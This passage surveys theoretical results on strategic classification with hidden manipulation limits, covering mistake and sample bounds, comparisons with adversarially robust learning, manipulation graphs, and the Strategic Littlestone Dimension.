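When the learner deploys a set of candidates, an unqualified agent moves to the nearest one if it is nearer than the target. The learner sees her there and can rule out only that candidate. If it had also seen x, it could have ruled out all the nearer ones too. Because each mistake provides so little information and only a 6ε share of agents are unqualified, a conservative learner needs on the order of |H|/ε agents, up to logarithmic factors.

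The paper leaves open whether other algorithms can do better. Correct rounds are of little use in general, but the learner can infer a lot from them in this construction. Suppose it keeps deploying the same wrong candidate c. Whenever it rejects an unqualified agent, she stays at x, so the learner sees x. A learner that knows how the construction sets the radii can infer that the target is nearer to x than c is, and rule out every candidate farther from x than c. On average this removes a third of the other wrong candidates, so about log|H|/ε agents are enough. No real learner would know how the radii are set, but this example shows that a linear lower bound for all algorithms would need a different construction.

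In *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* (2024), Cohen, Mansour and colleagues study a learner that knows the manipulation graph. This learner can find out x by accepting everyone or rejecting everyone, so it needs no more samples than if it had been shown x. As in the online case, this helps less when the radii are hidden. Cohen and colleagues also study an unknown graph from a known finite family, but there the learner sees both x and Δ. Ahmadi and colleagues cover an unknown graph when the learner sees only Δ, but they bound the number of mistakes, not the number of samples.

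For hidden radii with only Δ visible, the best known bounds for general algorithms are still a lower bound of log|H|/ε and an upper bound of roughly |H|/ε. More recent papers do not close this gap. Shao, Xie and Yang assume that the learner knows the possible moves, as do Hutton and colleagues. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (2026) shows that manipulation can make a learnable class unlearnable even when the costs are very simple, and looks for extra structure that prevents this.

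### When the learner sees neither

Shao and colleagues show that in the setting (⊥, ⊥), every algorithm needs on the order of |H|/ε agents, up to logarithmic factors. Trying the classifiers in H one by one achieves this bound.

The proof reuses the star with a centre and n leaves, where candidate i accepts only leaf i. Most agents are qualified and start at the centre, from which they can reach any leaf. Each leaf except the target's holds a share 3ε of the agents, all of them unqualified and unable to move to another leaf. A wrong candidate therefore has a loss of 3ε. To find the target, the learner has to find the one leaf with no unqualified agents.

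This is a version of the bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines and learns about a machine only by playing it. Each set of leaves that the learner can accept is a machine, and the payout is whether the learner wrongly accepts an unqualified agent. Accepting a single leaf is a slow test, because even if the leaf is not the target, an unqualified agent starts there with a probability of only 1/(n − 1). Accepting many leaves at once is no faster. With 1,000 leaves, a learner that accepts 500 of them wrongly accepts 50.05% of unqualified agents if the target is not among the 500 and 49.95% if it is. Detecting such a small difference takes on the order of a million unqualified agents.

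If the learner could see Δ, the same example would be easy. It could reject everyone, so that all agents stay where they are, and wait until it has seen unqualified agents on every leaf but one. This takes only about ln n/(3ε) agents, so this lower bound can't settle the open problem for (⊥, Δ) either. Like the bound for proper learners, this one requires ε to be below about 1/(3n).

### When no distance orders the candidates

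So far all agents have manipulated within a ball, and the learner could use x to tell which candidates are nearer. Real options may not follow any such order. Of two applicants with identical files, one might be able to afford a test tutor but not to change schools, while the other has no money for a tutor but could move in with relatives near a better school. The first applicant could then meet a rule based on test scores, and the second could meet one based on schools.

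Shao and colleagues show that with arbitrary manipulation sets, learning can take nearly |H|/ε agents even if the learner sees x first and Δ afterwards. In their example, every agent has the same original features, x = 0, so seeing x doesn't help. Candidate classifier i accepts only point i. A fraction 1 − 6ε of the agents are qualified and can reach every point. The rest are unqualified. For each unqualified agent, the n candidates are put in a random order, and the agent can reach the points of the candidates that come before the target.

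A wrong candidate comes before the target half the time, so its loss is again 3ε. This resembles the construction for conservative algorithms, except that there the order was written into x, and here the learner never sees it. If an unqualified agent moves to point j, the learner can rule out candidate j, but it cannot tell which other points she could have reached.

Because (x, Δ) is the easiest of the four settings, the lower bound holds in all of them. It also implies a lower bound on the number of mistakes online. If an online algorithm made far fewer than |H| mistakes, the learner could convert it into one that needs far fewer than |H|/ε samples, which is impossible. The table lists the paper's bounds without constants or smaller logarithmic factors, and N stands for |H|.

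| Manipulation | Feedback | Mistakes online | Random agents needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | (x, Δ) | log N | log N / ε |
| Ball | (⊥, (x, Δ)) | N, but at most √(T log N) in T rounds | at most log² N / ε; proper learners N / ε |
| Ball | (⊥, Δ) | N | conservative learners N / ε; optimum open |
| Ball | (⊥, ⊥) | N | N / ε |
| Arbitrary | all four | N | N / ε |

The linear lower bounds all use classes in which each candidate accepts a single point. Without manipulation, the learner can reject everyone until it meets a qualified agent, whose features identify the target, so it makes one mistake however many candidates there are. The standard measures of a class's complexity, the VC dimension for random samples and the Littlestone dimension for online learning, are both 1 for these classes, so neither can explain the factor N. Shao and colleagues leave open which measure could.

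## What must be known about the hidden set: robust learning and manipulation graphs

Learning theory usually measures the complexity of a class by a dimension instead of its size, because even an infinite class can be easy to learn. The VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension is the largest number of points that the classifiers in H can label in every possible way. Without manipulation, a class is learnable from random samples exactly when its VC dimension d is finite, and the learner then needs on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples.

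The Littlestone dimension plays the same role online. Suppose an adversary repeatedly shows the learner a point, waits for the prediction and declares it wrong, as long as some classifier in H agrees with all the labels declared so far. The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes the adversary can force this way, and Littlestone's optimal algorithm never makes more. The eight test cut-offs in the earlier example have VC dimension 1, because no cut-off accepts a lower score and rejects a higher one. Their Littlestone dimension is 3, because the adversary can choose scores so that each declared label rules out only half of the remaining cut-offs.

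Shao and colleagues prove most of their lower bounds using single-point classes. Both dimensions of these classes are 1, yet hidden radii can raise the number of mistakes from one to n − 1. Only the possible manipulations differ between the two cases, so no measure that depends on H alone can give the right number of mistakes in both.

### Attackers instead of applicants

Before the 2023 paper, Omar Montasser had worked on a similar problem, adversarially robust learning. In that setting, an attacker may replace x with any point z in a perturbation set U(x), for example by changing an image too slightly for anyone to notice. The robust loss of h on an example (x, y) is 1 if h mislabels any point in U(x), and 0 otherwise. Shao and colleagues mention this work in one sentence, which describes adversarial perturbations as another type of strategic source. They do not compare the results, but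 comparing the two sets of definitions explains much of why hidden manipulation is hard.

For an example with the label −1, both losses require a classifier to reject every point within reach. For the label +1, the robust loss requires it to accept every point within reach, while the strategic loss requires it to accept at least one. Of the two applicants with a credit score of 620, the qualified one can change her score by 40 points and the unqualified one by 10. A cut-off of 650 classifies both correctly under the strategic loss. A perfect robust classifier would have to accept every score from 580 to 660 and reject every score from 610 to 630, which is impossible. The assumption that a perfect classifier exists is therefore much stronger in robust learning.

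*VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) assumes that the learner knows U. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) drops this assumption and considers what the learner could use instead, such as a perfect attack oracle. The learner submits a classifier and an example (x, y), and the oracle either confirms that the classifier is right on all of U(x) or returns a point z in U(x) where it is wrong.

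Their simplest algorithm cycles through the training examples, submitting each one to the oracle with its current classifier. Whenever the oracle returns a point z, the algorithm passes (z, y) to an ordinary online learner and takes the updated classifier. It stops after a full pass without a successful attack. If L is the Littlestone dimension of H, the algorithm makes at most L updates, and (L + log(1/δ))/ε training examples are enough up to a constant factor. The number of examples a second algorithm needs depends only on the VC dimension and a related quantity, but that algorithm may call the oracle exponentially many times.

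The number of calls any algorithm makes to a perfect attack oracle must grow at least like log log L, where L is the Littlestone dimension of the class, so L must be finite. For a class of n cut-offs, the number must grow like log n, which is L itself. Montasser and colleagues conclude that a class is robustly learnable with this oracle exactly when L is finite.

Real attack programs often miss successful attacks, so the 2021 paper also studies a live attacker who may be imperfect. The attacker knows the current classifier and sends perturbed points. The learner sees each perturbed point z but not the original x, and then learns the true label. Littlestone's algorithm suffers at most L successful attacks, whatever the perturbation sets are.

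### What a mistake reveals

The learner facing a live attacker and the strategic learner in the setting (⊥, Δ) both see where the other side ended up and the true label. Yet the learner facing the attacker makes at most L mistakes, while the strategic learner can make |H| − 1. The bounds differ because a mistake implies different things about the target h* in the two settings.

| Mistake | What follows about h* |
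|---|---|
| An attack succeeds at z, true label +1 | h* accepts z |
| An attack succeeds at z, true label −1 | h* rejects z |
| The learner accepts an unqualified agent at Δ | h* rejects Δ |
| The learner rejects a qualified agent at x | h* accepts x or some other point she can reach |

In robust learning, h* classifies every point in U(x) correctly, so its label at z must be y. Every successful attack therefore gives the learner an ordinary training example, (z, y), which it can use without knowing x or U. A false acceptance in the strategic model works the same way. The target would have rejected the agent at every point she could reach, and she reached Δ, so the target must reject Δ.

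A false rejection, by contrast, doesn't give the learner a labelled example. The target accepts some point within the agent's reach, but the learner knows neither which point that is nor which points are within reach. Under ball manipulation, a learner who knows x can at least infer that the target accepts a point nearer to x than any the deployed classifier accepts, and Strategic Halving relies on this.

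Suppose there are n candidate classifiers, and candidate i accepts only point i. In the robust problem, the learner rejects every point. An attack can then succeed only at a point labeled +1. This must be the one point the target accepts, so the learner can identify the target after one mistake.

In the strategic problem, a learner that rejects everything can make the same uninformative mistake forever, as on the star. To avoid this, it has to accept some point i, where an unqualified agent may then appear. That mistake gives the learner an ordinary example, (i, −1), but rules out only candidate i. The one example that would identify the target, a point that h* labels +1, may never appear.

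### Two reasons to look outside the class

In both lines of work, a learner may have to output a classifier outside H. In the 2019 paper, Montasser and colleagues prove that some classes of VC dimension 1 are not robustly learnable by any proper learner, even one that knows U and gets arbitrarily many examples.

Their construction has 3m points with the label +1, whose perturbation sets do not overlap. Each candidate rejects one point in each of m perturbation sets and accepts everything else. No two candidates reject the same point, so the VC dimension is at most 1. The training data are drawn uniformly from the 2m points on which the target is robust. After m examples, the learner still can't distinguish at least m of these points from the m points on which the target fails. Every candidate fails on m points, and on average at least half of these failures fall among the 2m points that the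 data are drawn from. The average robust loss is therefore at least 1/4, so the loss exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. Combining such classes for every m gives one class that no proper learner can robustly learn.

An improper learner solves this example by accepting everything. Montasser and colleagues show that every class of finite VC dimension has an improper learner that succeeds, although the number of training examples it needs can be exponential in the VC dimension.

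This resembles the 2023 result that proper learners need on the order of |H|/ε agents while the union of two candidates needs far fewer. In both hard examples, the improper learner succeeds by accepting more points than any candidate does, but the proper learners fail for different reasons. In the 2019 example, the learner can compute every candidate's loss on the sample, but those losses predict too little about points outside it. This can happen only with a very large class, because for a finite H and a known U, about log|H|/ε examples are enough for a proper learner, by the same calculation as in ordinary classification. In the 2023 example, the learner can't compute the losses even on the sample, because it doesn't observe the radii. If it did, log|H|/ε agents would be enough there too.

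Even when the manipulation sets are known, learning an infinite class can fail. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* adapts the idea of private points from the 2019 paper to strategic agents on the real line. Suppose every agent can move by up to 1/3 and there is one candidate for each subset S of the numbers 1 to n. For every i in S, the candidate accepts one point just above i, at an offset that no other candidate uses. Before manipulation, the VC dimension is 1. But an agent at i + 1/3 can reach an accepted point exactly when i is in S, so after manipulation the candidates label these n agents in all 2ⁿ possible ways.

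A more elaborate version gives a single class whose VC dimension after manipulation is infinite for every radius. Even improper learning fails for this class, because its labels after manipulation are ordinary functions of x, and no learner can learn a class of functions with infinite VC dimension. In robust learning, by contrast, every class of finite VC dimension is learnable when U is known.

The same paper shows that such examples depend on artificial classes. A class remains learnable if one formula with finitely many real parameters describes its candidate classifiers and another formula describes who can move where. The formulas may use arithmetic, exponentials, comparisons and logical quantifiers, which covers linear classifiers and most familiar distances. But each agent's options must be a known function of x, so the theorem does not apply to hidden personal limits.

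### An unknown graph from a known family

Cohen and colleagues get positive results by assuming a manipulation graph in which each agent can reach at most k other points. If the learner knows the graph, the VC dimension after manipulation is at most about d log(kd), where d is the VC dimension of H. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), a survey, summarizes this as showing that every learnable class stays learnable under manipulation, which is true only for finite k. The class described above is a counterexample on the real line, where agents have infinitely many options.

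If the graph is known, the learner can also learn from false rejections, because the target must accept one of at most k + 1 known points. The algorithm of Cohen and colleagues runs many copies of an ordinary online learner and takes a weighted vote among them. After a false rejection, it replaces every copy that would have rejected all the points the target might accept with up to k + 1 new copies, and updates each new copy with a different one of these points, labeled +1. At least one new copy receives a correct example. The mistake bound is on the order of L · k log k, where L is the Littlestone dimension of H. In general, a deterministic learner can't guarantee fewer than L(k − 1) mistakes.

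But the learner may not know the graph. A lender may know an applicant's credit score but not whether it is easiest for her to open a new card, get a raise or change jobs. Cohen and colleagues also consider a learner that knows only a finite family 𝒢 of graphs containing the true one. This learner sees x before it deploys a classifier and sees Δ afterwards.

To learn from random agents, the learner deploys a classifier that accepts everything except x. The agent then moves to one of her options, which Cohen and colleagues assume she picks at random, and so reveals one arrow of the graph. After enough agents, the learner looks for a graph in 𝒢 and a candidate in H that together fit all the observed arrows and labels. Many graphs may fit, since adding arrows never contradicts an observed move, so the learner takes the fitting graph with the fewest arrows from the sampled points. Up to logarithmic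 factors, this takes (d log k + k log|𝒢|)/ε agents.

Not knowing the graph adds even less in the online setting, where the mistake bound is of the order of L · k log k + log|𝒢|. The learner accepts at every point that fewer than half of the remaining graphs connect to x. If an unqualified agent turns up at such a point, at least half of the remaining graphs are wrong. Cohen and colleagues prove that some dependence on log|𝒢| is unavoidable in the number of samples, and nearly unavoidable in the number of mistakes a deterministic learner makes.

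These bounds show how much different kinds of prior knowledge help. If everyone has the same unknown radius, with 100 possible values, 𝒢 has 100 members and log₂|𝒢| is less than 7. If each of 1,000 feature vectors has its own radius, with two possible values, 𝒢 has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ members and log₂|𝒢| is 1,000.

Even so, a single graph gives agents with the same features the same options, so it can't represent both applicants at 620. The 2023 lower bound for arbitrary manipulation sets relies on agents who all have the same x but different options, which can include almost every point. Cohen and colleagues avoid that bound by assuming one common graph with few options per agent, rather than by learning individual differences. When agents manipulate within a ball and the learner sees x first, Strategic Halving makes at most log₂|H| mistakes without requiring a bound on k or a family of graphs.

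The timing of x matters as much here as it does for hidden radii. Cohen and colleagues give an example with n candidates and n graphs in which every deterministic learner can be made to err n − 1 times if it sees x and Δ only after deploying its classifier. Each agent in the example has at most two options, so a small k does not help.

### A dimension that includes the manipulations

Shao and colleagues asked whether some combinatorial measure characterizes learnability in strategic classification, as the VC and Littlestone dimensions do in ordinary learning. Ahmadi and colleagues provide one for learners that know the manipulation graph and see only Δ. Their Strategic Littlestone Dimension describes the same kind of game as the ordinary Littlestone dimension, but the learner can be wrong in more ways.

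Suppose the adversary picks an agent at x. The learner may wrongly reject her, in which case it sees her at x with the label +1. Or it may wrongly accept her at x or at any point she can reach, in which case it sees that point with the label −1. In the adversary's plan, which has the form of a tree, each of these outcomes gets its own branch. Every path through the tree must fit some candidate in H:

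- After a false rejection at x, the candidate must accept x or a point that agents at x can reach.
- After a false acceptance at v, there must be a starting point from which agents can get to v and for which the candidate rejects every option.

The dimension is the depth of the deepest such tree. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that, for every class and every graph, it equals the smallest possible number of mistakes for a deterministic learner. The algorithm that achieves this minimum accepts a point exactly when a false acceptance there would lower the dimension of the remaining candidates.

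For n single-point candidates, the new dimension is 1 if nobody can move. On a star where everyone can move one step, it is n − 1. If everyone can move anywhere, it is 0, because every candidate accepts everyone and the learner can do the same. More manipulation can therefore make a problem easier, and neither the Littlestone dimension nor a bound that grows with k reflects this.

This answers the question for a known graph and a deterministic learner. Ahmadi and colleagues leave the question open for randomised learners, and their examples show that randomisation can lower the number of mistakes by more than any constant factor. The later lower bound of Hutton and colleagues covers randomised learners, but it applies to the worst graph with a given k, not to each graph separately.

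Even the definition needs to change when personal limits are hidden, because whether a candidate fits a false rejection at x depends on what the agent could reach, and agents with the same x no longer have the same options.

### When no candidate is perfect

The 2023 paper's other open question concerns the agnostic case, in which every candidate makes some mistakes and the learner tries to do nearly as well as the best one. A crude solution works in all four feedback settings. The learner always finds out whether the candidate it deployed was right, so it can choose among candidates with a standard bandit algorithm. Its expected number of mistakes exceeds that of the best candidate by at most the order of √(T|H| log|H|). Ignoring constants, with a thousand candidates this excess falls to 1% of all rounds after about 69 million rounds. At the rate √(T log|H|), which is the best possible without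 manipulation, it would take about 69,000.

For a known graph, the algorithm of Hutton and colleagues achieves the faster rate, and they prove that this requires deploying classifiers outside H. A learner restricted to H does worse whenever T is below about |H|²/log|H|. They assume a known graph partly because the 2023 lower bound of |H| mistakes rules out such refined bounds when the manipulations are unknown. But that lower bound reaches |H| only after about |H|² rounds, when √(T log|H|) is already larger than |H|, so it leaves open whether hidden radii allow the faster rate in the agnostic case.

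The results for unknown graphs are weaker. For random agents, Cohen and colleagues guarantee only a loss within a factor k of that of the best combination of graph and candidate. The learner sees one of an agent's options at a time, so it can't directly estimate how often a graph matches the whole set. Online, Ahmadi and colleagues study a deterministic learner that sees only Δ. Its number of mistakes is at most on the order of k times the sum of the best candidate's mistakes, the largest Strategic Littlestone Dimension in the family (times a logarithmic factor), and log|𝒢|. Here k is the number of points an agent could reach if all the graphs in 𝒢 were combined.

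Ahmadi and colleagues also allow each agent to follow a different graph, which comes closest to personal manipulation. Their bound grows by about k for every agent whose options differ from those in the best single graph. The bound is useful if such agents are rare. If they make up 10% of the population and k is 20, the extra term is about twice the number of rounds, so the bound guarantees nothing.
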